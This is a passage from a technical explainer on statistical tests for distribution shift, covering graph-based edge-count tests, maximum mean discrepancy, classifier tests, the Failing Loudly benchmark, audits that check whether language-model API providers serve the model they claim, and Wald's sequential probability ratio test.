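- A–B, 2 km, joins two training points.
- A–C, 3 km, joins two training points. The next shortest edge, B–C, would close a loop.
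- D–F, 4 km, joins two test points. The next shortest edge, E–F, would also close a loop.
- B–D, 5 km, joins a training point to a test point and completes the tree.

The tree runs from C through A and B to D, where it branches to E and F. Only B–D is a cross edge. Without a shift, the expected number of cross edges is 2mn/(m + n) = 3. The p-value comes from keeping the tree fixed and shuffling the labels. Of the 20 ways to label three of the six points as training, only the actual labeling and the one that swaps the two groups give a single cross edge, so the p-value is 0.10. With only six points, the test cannot raise an alarm at an alpha of 0.05, however far apart the two groups are.

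Removing the cross edges breaks the tree into pieces that each contain points from only one sample. These pieces correspond to runs, and there is one more piece than there are cross edges. In one dimension, the tree links each point to the next, and the test is exactly the runs test (Kanekar, 2025, *Power properties of the two-sample test based on the nearest neighbors graph*).

Replacing every brightness by its logarithm leaves their order unchanged, so it cannot affect the one-dimensional test. In several dimensions, however, measuring one coordinate in millimetres instead of centimetres changes the distances and can produce a different tree. The permutation test keeps the false-alarm rate at or below alpha whichever distance the owner chooses, but its power depends on that choice. The owner still has to shuffle whole examinations, because the tree tends to link the four mammograms of one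 woman to each other.

### What the edge count measures

Friedman and Rafsky conjectured that their test would have power against differences of every kind. The proof took twenty years. Henze and Penrose (1999), in *On the Multivariate Runs Test*, let both samples grow while their proportions settle at w for training and 1 − w for test. They proved that the number of cross edges R, divided by the number of observations, converges to a fixed number:

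$$\frac{R}{m+n} \;\to\; 2w(1-w)\int \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{w\,p(x)+(1-w)\,q(x)}\,dx.$$

The formula follows from the same reasoning as for neighbours in the sorted list. As the samples grow, the edges become so short that both ends lie at nearly the same point x. The share of training observations there is w p(x) divided by the denominator in the formula, and the rest are test observations. Each end of the edge is a training or test observation with those probabilities, independently of the other end. Averaging the chance of a mixed pair over all x gives the limit.

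If P and Q are equal, the integral is 1 and the limit is 2w(1 − w). Henze and Penrose show that the limit is strictly lower for any two distributions whose densities differ on more than a negligible set. The test is therefore consistent, meaning that its power approaches 100% as the sample grows, for every fixed shift of this kind and in any number of dimensions. Consistency does not guarantee that the power rises quickly, as the 900 observations for the standard example show.

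The theorem also identifies the edge count as an estimate of a divergence. With equal samples, one minus twice the limit is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\int \frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{p(x)+q(x)}\,dx,$$

known as the Henze-Penrose divergence. It is 0 when P and Q are equal and 1 when they do not overlap, and it is symmetric. The standard example has a D of 0.059. The four makes of scanner, with a sum in place of the integral, have 0.056, although their Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite. As with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, mixing the two distributions in the denominator prevents the infinity.

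An owner can estimate D from the tree as 1 − 2R/(m + n), without estimating either density, but the estimate is noisy. Henze and Penrose found that when there is no shift and the samples are the same size, the variance of R is about (m + n)/4 in every dimension. With 100 observations in each sample, the estimated D then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, which is larger than D itself in the standard example.

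### Why a change of spread disappears in high dimension

In Friedman and Rafsky's own simulations, the edge count had low power in low dimensions, but on normal data with more than 20 dimensions its power was comparable to that of likelihood-ratio tests, according to *Graph-Based Tests for Two-Sample Comparisons of Categorical Data* (2012). *Multivariate Goodness of Fit Procedures for Unbinned Data* (2011) reports that they also compared it with a tree-based version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and that the edge count did better above five dimensions.

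In *A new graph-based two-sample test for multivariate and object data*, Chen and Friedman (2013) found a case where the edge-count test fails. They simulated two samples of 1,000 points each in 100 dimensions. When the means were a distance of 1 apart, the test usually detected the difference. When they also raised the standard deviation of the second sample from 1 to 1.1, the test usually missed the difference, even though the distributions were further apart.

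In a typical run, the tree had 979 cross edges, close to the 1,000 expected without a shift. But 991 edges joined two points of the first sample and only 29 joined two points of the second, when about 500 of each would be expected. The extra edges within the first sample offset the missing edges within the second, so the number of cross edges barely changed.

This happens because of how distances behave in many dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a standard normal point almost always lies about 10 from the centre, and a point with standard deviation 1.1 lies about 11 from it, so the first sample forms a shell inside the second. Two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras two outer points are typically about √(11² + 11²) = 15.6 apart, while an outer point and an inner point are about √(11² + 10²) = 14.9 apart. Outer points therefore tend to link to inner ones, which creates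 cross edges even though the shells barely overlap.

With enough data, the outer shell would fill until its points had close neighbours within the shell, as the consistency theorem requires. Chen and Friedman estimate that the number of points that fit on a sphere of radius 1, with every pair more than 1 apart, is around 10¹⁰ in 30 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 65. Filling the shell in high dimension would therefore take too much data for consistency to help in practice with detecting a change of spread.

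### Counting the two samples separately

Chen and Friedman kept the tree and changed what they count. Their generalized edge-count test uses the number of edges within the training sample, R_P, and the number within the test sample, R_Q, and measures how far the pair is from its expected values. The later literature writes the statistic as a sum of two squares:

$$S = Z_w^2 + Z_d^2.$$

Z_w is a weighted sum of the two counts and Z_d is their difference. The owner standardizes each by subtracting its mean over shuffled labels and dividing by its standard deviation over shuffled labels. A shift of the mean raises both counts and so increases Z_w. A change of spread in high dimension raises one count and lowers the other, which moves Z_d away from zero. With equal sample sizes, Z_w is the old test's standardized cross-edge count with its sign reversed, so the new test adds only Z_d. When nothing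 has changed, S approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, which gives a threshold of 5.99 at an alpha of 0.05. Chen and Friedman found the approximation good enough for samples in the hundreds.

They compared the tests on normal data with 50 observations in each sample. Hotelling's test, the standard comparison of averages for several variables at once, served as a benchmark. The figures are alarms in 100 trials at an alpha of 0.05, and both graph tests use a denser graph made of five successive trees:

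| Difference between the samples | Dimensions | Hotelling | Edge count | Generalized edge count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means 0.8 apart | 10 | 71 | 47 | 34 |
| Means 2 apart | 90 | 26 | 92 | 83 |
| Standard deviation 1.4 times as large | 2 | 7 | 41 | 56 |
| Standard deviation 1.15 times as large | 20 | 5 | 18 | 80 |

Hotelling's test loses most of its power in 90 dimensions because it has to estimate the covariance of every pair of variables from only 100 observations, which the edge count doesn't need to do. The generalized test loses some power to detect a shift in the mean but gains a lot of power to detect a change in spread, so it is a good choice unless the owner knows that only the mean can change.

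The cancellation also occurs in real data. Chen and Friedman compared weekdays with weekends using phone calls among 87 people at an American institute. They drew a network of who called whom for each of 330 days and defined the distance between two days as the number of calling links that differed. With three trees, there were 508 cross edges against an expected 403, so the old test, which detects only a shortage of such edges, found no difference. The generalized test did find one, because weekdays had 330 edges among themselves where 504 were expected, and weekends had 149 where 80 were expected. Their tentative explanation is that people call much the same friends every weekend, while their working calls vary more.

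### Denser graphs and recent results

A single tree uses few of the available distances. To make a denser graph, the owner can build a second tree from edges that the first did not use, then a third, or link each point to its K nearest neighbours. In the comparison above, using one tree instead of five would have cut the edge count's alarms in the second row from 92 to 61. Kanekar proved that more neighbours raise the power of the nearest-neighbour version, provided K grows more slowly than the fourth root of the total sample size. But if every point is linked to every other, the counts depend only on the sample sizes and the test has no power. Chen and Friedman suggest five trees as a starting point for samples in the hundreds. Kanekar also recommends a two-sided test, which would react to a surplus of cross edges like the one in the phone data.

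Theory now explains part of the change between low and high dimension. Chen (2026), in *Dimension Changes the Scale-Signal Channel in Nearest-Neighbor Two-Sample Testing*, analyses the generalized test on a graph that links each point to its nearest neighbour. In one dimension, the signal from a change of spread is in the sum of the two counts, and the smallest change the test can detect shrinks like N to the power −1/4, so halving it takes 16 times the data. When the number of dimensions d grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, the signal is in their difference, and the smallest detectable change can shrink almost as fast as N to the power −1/2, divided by d. Halving it then takes only about four times the data, apart from the effect of d. For a shift of the mean, the exponent is −1/4 in both settings.

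The dimensions in that theorem are small. At the ratio for which Chen evaluates the rate, a million observations correspond to three or four dimensions. The result applies as samples grow, and we can infer little from it about 50 images with thousands of features.

For such data, the evidence still comes from simulations. Chen (2026), in *Cursive*, a survey of these methods, reports one with 100 observations per sample and up to 30,000 correlated variables. With d variables, the standard deviations differed by a factor of 1 + 1/√d, a difference of only 0.6% at the largest size. The generalized test kept nearly 100% power throughout, while the original edge-count test and two popular distance and kernel tests, including maximum mean discrepancy, lost substantial power. Chen and Friedman designed their statistic for a pure change of spread like this one, so the simulation doesn't establish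 a general ranking. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) reports that the original edge-count test had significantly less power than a new kernel test in both 10 and 100 dimensions. Chen attributes the kernel tests' weakness against changes of spread to the same cancellation, because maximum mean discrepancy also adds together the similarities within the two samples. The survey describes a kernel test that keeps them separate.

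## Two-sample tests on images and text

An image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers. The owner could run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on every pixel, but 784 tests at an alpha of 0.05 could raise around 39 false alarms when nothing has changed. The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. A pixel then counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.05/784, or 0.000064. With ten images in each sample, the p-value is that low only if the pixel is brighter in every test image than in every training image, or darker in every one.

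When few pixels shift, a test that combines all the pixels into one sum can need more images than testing each pixel separately. Suppose an image has 784 independent pixels, each known to be normal with mean 0 and variance 1 in training, and the mean of one pixel shifts by 0.5 in use. For 80% power, a two-sided test on that pixel alone needs about 31 images, and testing all 784 pixels with the Bonferroni correction needs about 94. A test that averages each pixel across images, squares the averages and adds them up needs about 410, because random variation in the 783 unchanged pixels makes the shift harder to detect. The summed test does better if every pixel shifts by 0.5, needing a single image while the corrected tests need about five.

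Pixel-by-pixel tests also ignore how pixels vary together, which is most of what makes an image recognisable. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, show this weakness on artificial data streams in which each feature keeps its distribution and only its relation to the class changes. They tested features and class together. Column-by-column Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests missed the change in two of the five stream families, while tests that compared whole rows caught it in all five.

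A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 as 128,256 tokens and the length of a typical long answer as 250 tokens, which allows about 10¹²⁷⁷ different answers. Two samples of a few hundred answers may have none in common, so comparing how often each answer appears can't show whether the samples come from the same distribution.

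The usual solution has three steps:

1. Reduce each input to K numbers, where K is small.
2. Run a two-sample test on the reduced data, either one test on all K numbers together or a separate test on each.
3. After separate tests, apply the Bonferroni correction and raise the alarm if the smallest p-value is below alpha/K.

With K = 32, the threshold for each test is 0.0016. The reduction can be a set of weighted sums of pixels, an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images), or the model already in use. The reference sample should be held-out images. A model is often more confident about images it was trained on, so its outputs on those could differ from its outputs on new images even without a shift.

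### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all K numbers together. It relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two observations are. A common choice is

$$k(x,x') = e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/\sigma},$$

which is 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With x and x′ drawn from P, and y and y′ from Q,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathrm{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathrm{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathrm{E}\,k(x,y).$$

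If P and Q are equal, the three averages are equal and cancel. If P and Q differ, observations from the same distribution are, on average, more alike than observations from different ones. To estimate MMD², the owner averages the kernel over pairs in the samples, excluding pairs of an observation with itself.

In the permutation example, the training values were −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the test values were 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. With σ set to 1, the three training pairs have similarities of 0.78, 0.61 and 0.96, which average 0.784. The three test pairs average 0.842, and the nine mixed pairs average 0.477. The estimate is 0.784 + 0.842 − 2 × 0.477 = 0.67. No split of the six values into two groups of three gives a higher estimate. Swapping the two groups gives the same estimate, so two of the 20 labellings reach it and the p-value is 0.10. The difference in averages gave a p-value of 0.05 because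 that test counted only increases.

A kernel implicitly turns each observation into a long list of features. MMD is equivalent to the distance between the average features of the two distributions, hence the "mean discrepancy" in its name. With the kernel above, these averages coincide only if P = Q, so with enough data the test detects any shift. The amount of data needed depends on σ. If σ is very large, the test does little more than compare ordinary averages, and if it is very small, almost every pair has a similarity near zero. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) follows the common practice of setting σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample.

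MMD compares pairs of data points, so its computing time grows with the square of the sample size. Pullu and colleagues approximated the kernel using averages of 200 random features on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Comparing about 2.75 million rows with 100,000 reference rows took 2.7 seconds on a computing cluster. The exact kernel took 36 seconds on samples of 3,000.

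### The classifier two-sample test

A classifier can learn which differences to look for. As in DetectShift, the owner trains one on half of each sample to tell training observations from test observations. The owner then counts the classifier's correct answers on the other half, rather than estimating a divergence. If the samples are the same size and the distribution hasn't shifted, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. A binomial test against that rate gives the p-value.

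Suppose the owner has 100 observations from each distribution in the standard example and holds back 50 of each to evaluate a classifier trained on the rest. The best possible classifier assigns everything above 0.25 to the test sample and is right 59.9% of the time. At an alpha of 0.05, the alarm requires at least 59 correct answers out of 100. Even if training produces exactly the right threshold, the classifier reaches 59 about 61% of the time. A test that compares the two samples' averages, using all 200 observations, has a power of 97%.

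Part of the loss comes from counting each answer as right or wrong. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) includes in its comparisons a variant that averages the classifier's scores, which in the standard example would raise the power to 80% on the same 100 held-out observations. The rest comes from using half the data for training. That half is wasted if the owner already knows to compare averages, but nobody knows in advance which combination of pixels a new scanner will change. The owner can also split the data for MMD, learning a kernel on one part and testing with it on the other.

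A person can also see what has changed by looking at the test images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the test sample, since these are the least like the training data.

### Testing the outputs of the model in use

The owner already has one classifier, the model itself, and can compare its outputs on new images with its outputs on the reference sample. Rabanser and colleagues credit this method to a 2018 paper by Lipton, Wang and Smola. It is called black-box shift detection because it requires only the model's outputs.

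The theory behind it covers label shift. Suppose that a model flags 90% of cancers and 20% of healthy cases. If a share π of the cases are cancers, the model flags

$$0.9\pi + 0.2(1-\pi) = 0.2 + 0.7\pi.$$

When π rises from 10% to 20%, the flagged share rises from 27% to 34%. If the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed and the model flags cancers and healthy cases at different rates, any change in π changes the flagged share, so the owner can detect label shift without seeing any labels. With more than two classes, the model's confusion matrix, the table of how often it assigns each true class to each predicted class, must have an inverse.

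The owner can compare the predicted classes with a chi-square test, or compare the softmax outputs, which are the probabilities the model gives each class. For ten softmax outputs, the owner can run ten Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests, each at an alpha of 0.005. The softmax outputs contain more information. If a blurrier scanner lowers the model's confidence from 95% to 70% without changing the predicted classes, only the tests on softmax outputs can detect the change.

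### The Failing Loudly benchmark

Rabanser and colleagues compared these detectors on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained the reductions on one part of the data and altered only the test images. The ten simulated shifts were:

- random noise at three strengths
- rotation, displacement and zoom at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to make a classifier err
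- the removal of images from one class
- two combinations of altered images with missing classes.

They varied the share of affected images from 10% to 100% and the number of test images from 10 to 10,000, and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data, with an alpha of 0.05. The table gives the share of shifts each detector found, averaged over all these conditions.

| What the detector compared | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
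|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Raw pixels, MMD | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Predicted classes, chi-square | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The softmax outputs did best overall. Dimensionality reduction helped most with small samples. At 10,000 images, separate tests on the raw pixels were only seven points behind. The classifier test did poorly with few images because it had almost nothing to learn from, but it improved quickly with more. Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate tests with the strict Bonferroni correction did about as well as MMD.

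The averages hide large differences between shifts. With 1,000 images, the softmax detector found 97% of the strongest rotations and zooms but 10% of the weakest noise, and its detection rate for that noise was still only 10% with 10,000 images. Removing images from one class is a pure label shift, for which the theory guarantees that the outputs change, but the detector found it only 40% of the time with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. Removing a tenth of one class lowers its share from 10% to about 9.1%, and the theory doesn't specify how many images are needed to detect a change that small.

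A small p-value is weak evidence that a shift will harm a model's accuracy. In one natural example, Rabanser and colleagues used COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. They trained a model on angles from 0 to 175 degrees and tested it on the rest. The detectors found the shift, but the model was just as accurate on the new angles.

The other case is MNIST, whose official training and test sets are supposed to be random samples of the same digits. The tests detected a shift between them, and the images that the classifier picked out included many sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred. A pixel-by-pixel comparison gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold. Thousands of researchers could use the data without noticing the difference, because it is barely visible and does not appear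 to reduce accuracy.

### Later comparisons

Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the benchmark in 2026. Their detection rates for MMD on raw pixels and for separate tests on random projections differed from the published rates by three to five percentage points on average. The two largest gaps, about 14 points each, were for the projections, and the researchers could not fully explain one of them. They did not rerun the tests on softmax outputs or the classifier test, so the replication does not confirm the benchmark's main conclusion.

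The results suggest that the softmax outputs had their advantage on adversarial shifts, which are designed to change a classifier's output while barely changing the pixels. With 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, the separate tests on pixels and projections detected none of these shifts, and MMD on pixels detected 7%. The softmax detector in the original study detected 83%, pooled over both datasets.

Roschewitz and colleagues found the opposite in their mammography experiments, where trained summaries of the images revealed far more scanner shifts than the model's outputs did. A good diagnostic model's outputs may depend little on which scanner produced an image, which makes them poorly suited to detecting a new scanner. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) uses an intermediate option, the numbers that a network computes just before its final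 classification layer. These can retain differences that are lost when the network reduces them to a few class probabilities.

More recent work relies less on simulated shifts. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) compares the CIFAR-10 test set with CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set for the same task. It also compares real MNIST digits with digits from generative models.

Pullu and colleagues injected an artificial change partway through the commercial Trendyol data and compared successive blocks of rows with a reference sample. Exact MMD and the separate tests on columns and projections flagged nearly every block, both before and after the change. The researchers attribute the column tests' alarms to identifier-like columns, whose values differed between the reference rows and later rows. The alarms were arguably correct, since the data did differ, but they were useless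 for finding the injected change.

The fast version of MMD did better after the researchers set its threshold using 29 blocks that preceded the change. When the change altered about 5% to 10% of the labels over the stream, the test flagged 80.4% of the affected blocks and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. That false-alarm rate is somewhat optimistic because it includes some of the blocks used to set the threshold. When the change altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the test could not reliably detect it.

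### How a reduction can hide a shift

A reduction sends many inputs to the same output, so Q can differ from P while the reduced data stay the same. The standard example shows how completely this can happen. Replace each observation x by its distance from 0.25:

$$r(x) = |x - 0.25|.$$

The values 0 and 0.5 both become 0.25, and any other two points equally far from 0.25 on opposite sides also share a value. P is centred 0.25 below this point and Q 0.25 above it, with the same variance, so they are mirror images and their reduced distributions are identical. The Kullback-Leibler divergence falls from 0.125 to zero, so even a million observations would give a test no more power than raising alarms at random.

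Dimensionality reduction cannot add information, so it cannot increase the divergence between the training and test distributions. It makes a shift easier to detect when it discards mostly noise, but harder when it discards the features that shifted. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that shifts hidden in this way are easy to construct, but speculate that they are extremely unlikely unless someone is trying to evade the test. The chest X-ray results of Roschewitz and colleagues are evidence against this, because a change in the proportion of women was barely detectable from the model's outputs, even though nobody had designed the change to evade detection.

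The distribution of outputs can also stay the same while the model gets worse. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 women, including 50 with cancer. After a scanner change, it misses ten of those cancers and flags ten more healthy women. It still flags 100 women, so a test on the predicted classes detects nothing. The owner can detect some of these shifts by testing several reductions and dividing alpha among them, but all of the tests can still miss a shift.

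### Auditing a language-model API

Much of the work on text concerns a change in the model. Companies sell access to language models through APIs, which return text but reveal little about the system behind them. A provider may quantize a model (store its weights at lower precision to save money), fine-tune it on new data or replace it. Here, P is the distribution of answers from the model the provider claims to serve, and Q is the distribution of answers from the API. An auditor comparing the two can choose the prompts, while a hospital has to use the images that come from its scanner.

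Gao and colleagues use MMD to test whether P = Q. Their kernel compares two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If each word is one token, "the cat sat down" and "the dog sat down" score 3. In simulations, they used 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages, with ten continuations per prompt from each of P and Q and up to 50 tokens per continuation. At an alpha of 0.05, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. (A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that can be used later to identify the text.) Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

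This kernel is itself a reduction that can hide a shift. Its MMD² is the sum, over all positions and tokens, of the squared differences in how often each token appears at each position. Suppose one model answers "red car" or "blue bus" with equal probability, and another does the same with "red bus" and "blue car". Each word appears at each position equally often in both models' answers, so the test cannot tell the models apart. A kernel that counts only identical answers would separate them given enough samples, but it does badly on small samples of long answers because hardly any of them are identical.

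In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints (individual models at individual providers) from nine companies that served Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's published weights, and they flagged 11 of the 31. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one was estimated to be about as far from Meta's weights as Llama 3 8B is from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, and the paper discloses that Liang co-founded that company.

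These detection rates do not hold for every model or change. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and that differences in serving software could trigger it even when the model was the same.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, try to get more from each paid answer. The auditor runs the genuine model locally and proceeds as follows:

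1. Ask the API for one answer to each prompt and generate many answers locally, typically 100 according to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs.
2. Score every answer by how far down the genuine model's list of likely next tokens its tokens lie, on a logarithmic scale.
3. Find where the API's answer ranks among the local ones, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
4. Test whether these fractions, one per prompt, spread evenly between 0 and 1.

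If the API serves the genuine model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. If its answers contain too many unlikely tokens, the ranks bunch towards one end. Zhu and colleagues report higher power than MMD for the same number of API calls. Their prompts look like ordinary user requests, so a dishonest provider would find it harder to recognise audit prompts and send them to the genuine model. The method requires a local copy of the model, so it can't test closed models.

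Other tests first turn text into numbers, much as image tests do with images. *You've Changed* (2025) computes individual features of the text and applies a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each. *ASK-NN* (2026) uses a language encoder to convert human and machine writing into vectors, then compares them with a nearest-neighbour test. The threshold from large-sample theory was unreliable on these vectors, but setting the threshold by shuffling the labels brought the false-alarm rate back close to alpha.

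### Cheaper and more sensitive audits

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token and record the log probabilities returned. They do this ten times for each of the two samples they compare, average the log probability of each token, and use the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages as the statistic in a permutation test. They repeat the request because log probabilities vary even when the model stays the same, for example with the other requests the server is processing.

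One study compared methods for detecting model changes on 290 altered versions of five small models, some of which differed from the original by a single step of fine-tuning. It scored each method by AUC, the probability that a test statistic is higher for a changed model than for an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. A test using log probabilities reached 0.915, and the MMD test of Gao and colleagues reached 0.670. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities and $146 with MMD. But only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

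Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that requirement by searching for prompts at which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses among tokens, to zero. Most prompts then always produce the same first token, but the outputs for these border inputs still vary between the two. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

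The method sends each of five border inputs to the model three times and compares the answers with 50 earlier ones. A single prompt would be unreliable because, when two tokens are equally likely, three answers from an unchanged model agree by chance a quarter of the time. This would happen on all five prompts in only about one in a thousand checks. On altered versions of nine models, the method had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.61 for MMD at the same cost. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints when they included those that required extra reasoning tokens.

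Both methods also detected suspected changes on live services, where it is harder to confirm whether a model has changed. Hourly tracking of log probabilities on 189 endpoints over more than four months found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on models with public weights. The providers the researchers contacted about earlier suspicions either did not reply or declined to give details. Tests with border inputs indicated lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints within 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger model.

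A failed equality test cannot by itself show whether a model was replaced or its software was updated. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats such failures only as evidence of different behaviour. To look for substitution, the study used fingerprinting, which matches an API's answers to those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers that it tested this way, 11 failed. A match to another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and a pass applies only to the period of the audit, since a reseller can change the model afterwards.

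## Sequential tests when both distributions are known

The tests so far run once, on a sample of fixed size. An owner whose images arrive one at a time would rather check them as they come in and stop once the answer is clear, but doing this with an ordinary test raises its false-alarm rate. Suppose the owner runs a two-sided 5% test at regular intervals on all the data collected so far, and sounds the alarm the first time the test rejects. If nothing has changed, the chance of an alarm is 14% after five looks, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes how McPherson calculated the figure for ten looks in clinical trials. He also found that testing at 1.07% each time would bring the overall rate back to 5%.

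Ten tests on separate data would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance rises more slowly when each look reuses the data from earlier ones, but an owner who keeps looking forever is certain to get a false alarm, because the average of unshifted data will eventually stray more than 1.96 standard deviations from its mean. McPherson's correction works only for a number of looks fixed in advance, and when there is no shift the owner usually has to collect the whole planned sample.

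### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald designed a test in April 1943, according to *Testing randomness* (2019), that can stop early with either verdict. The owner chooses a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each observation x, add its log-likelihood ratio, ln(q(x)/p(x)).
3. Announce a shift if the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α).
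4. Announce that there is no shift if the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).
5. Otherwise, take another observation.

In the standard example, each observation x adds 0.5x − 0.125 to the total, and with both error rates at 5% the boundaries are ±ln 19, or about ±2.94. The earlier total of 1.875, from 25 observations, lies between them, so an owner whose total had not already crossed a boundary would keep sampling.

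*Topics in the Design of Experiments* (Coad, 2020) gives the full argument for the boundaries. If the upper boundary is ln B, every sequence of data that ends there is at least B times as likely under Q as under P. Summing over these sequences shows that the probability of announcing a shift under Q, 1 − β, is at least B times the probability of announcing one under P, α. So α is at most (1 − β)/B. The same reasoning at the lower boundary, ln A, shows that β is at most A(1 − α). Treating both inequalities as equalities and solving for A and B gives the boundaries in the list.

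They are inequalities because the total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. This overshoot makes the test a little stricter than the owner asked for. In the standard example, the overshoot averages about 0.3, so boundaries at ±2.94 produce error rates near 4% and an average sample of about 24. Narrowing the boundaries to about ±2.65 restores the 5% error rates and shortens the average sample to about 21.

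### How many observations it takes

The average sample size follows from Wald's equation: if the decision to stop depends only on the data seen so far, the average final total equals the average contribution of one observation times the average number of observations. Under Q, one observation contributes KL(Q||P) on average. Ignoring overshoot, the final total is the upper boundary with probability 1 − β and the lower boundary with probability β, so

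$$\mathrm{E}_Q[N] \approx \frac{(1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} + \beta\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}.$$

In the standard example, the numerator is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94 = 2.65 nats, and dividing by 0.125 gives 21.2 observations. Under P, the total falls by an average of KL(P||Q) per observation, which is also 0.125 here, so the test takes about 21 observations to conclude that nothing has changed. A fixed-size test with the same two error rates needs 44.

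The numerator is the KL divergence of the verdict's distribution under Q from its distribution under P. It measures how much evidence a reliable verdict requires, and each observation supplies KL(Q||P) of that evidence on average. Coad proves that no test can have a smaller average sample size than this formula gives.

The saving grows as the owner demands more certainty:

| Both error rates | Fixed size | Sequential, mean 0 or 0.5 | Sequential, mean 0.25 |
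|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44 | 21 | 35 |
| 1% | 87 | 36 | 84 |
| 0.1% | 153 | 55 | 191 |

The last column is for data that come from neither P nor Q. If the true mean is 0.25, halfway between the means of P and Q, the total has no drift and reaches a boundary only by chance. At an error rate of 0.1%, this takes longer on average than the fixed-size test. Even when the data come from P or Q, some runs are much longer than average. At 5% error rates, roughly one run in twelve takes more than 44 observations, although very long runs are exponentially rare.

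Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test can lower these averages without raising an error rate. If the observations are i.i.d. and P and Q are fully specified, any test whose false-alarm and miss rates are both no higher than those of a sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average under P, and at least as many on average under Q. Such a test therefore cannot save observations under one distribution by taking more under the other. The theorem does not cover data from a third distribution, such as the one with mean 0.25.

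Wald had already argued for this result while ignoring overshoot. The 1948 proof handles overshoot by assigning penalties to errors and observations. The idea, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) summarises it, is that for suitable weights Wald's test minimises a weighted sum of the two error probabilities and the two average sample sizes. Another test with no higher error probabilities therefore cannot have a lower weighted sum of average sample sizes. Since almost all of that weight can be put on either sample size, the other test cannot have a lower average for either one.

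A hospital may find it impractical to update the total after every image, but it can update it after each batch instead. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his finding that when the error rates are small, three batches are enough to match the average sample size of Wald's test to a first approximation. Two are enough in symmetric cases, such as the standard example with equal error rates. The first batch is slightly larger than the average sample size of Wald's test, and the owner collects another only if the total is still between the boundaries.

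### A change at an unknown time

Wald's test assumes that the whole stream comes from either P or Q, but a new scanner arrives partway through. By then the test would probably have reached its lower boundary and stopped. Removing the lower boundary doesn't help, because the total keeps falling until the shift begins. After 1,000 unshifted observations the total is around −125, and about 1,000 shifted observations are needed to bring it back to zero.

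E. S. Page's remedy, published in 1954, was to stop the total from falling below zero. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, starts at W₀ = 0 and follows the rule

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ln\frac{q(x_t)}{p(x_t)}\right),$$

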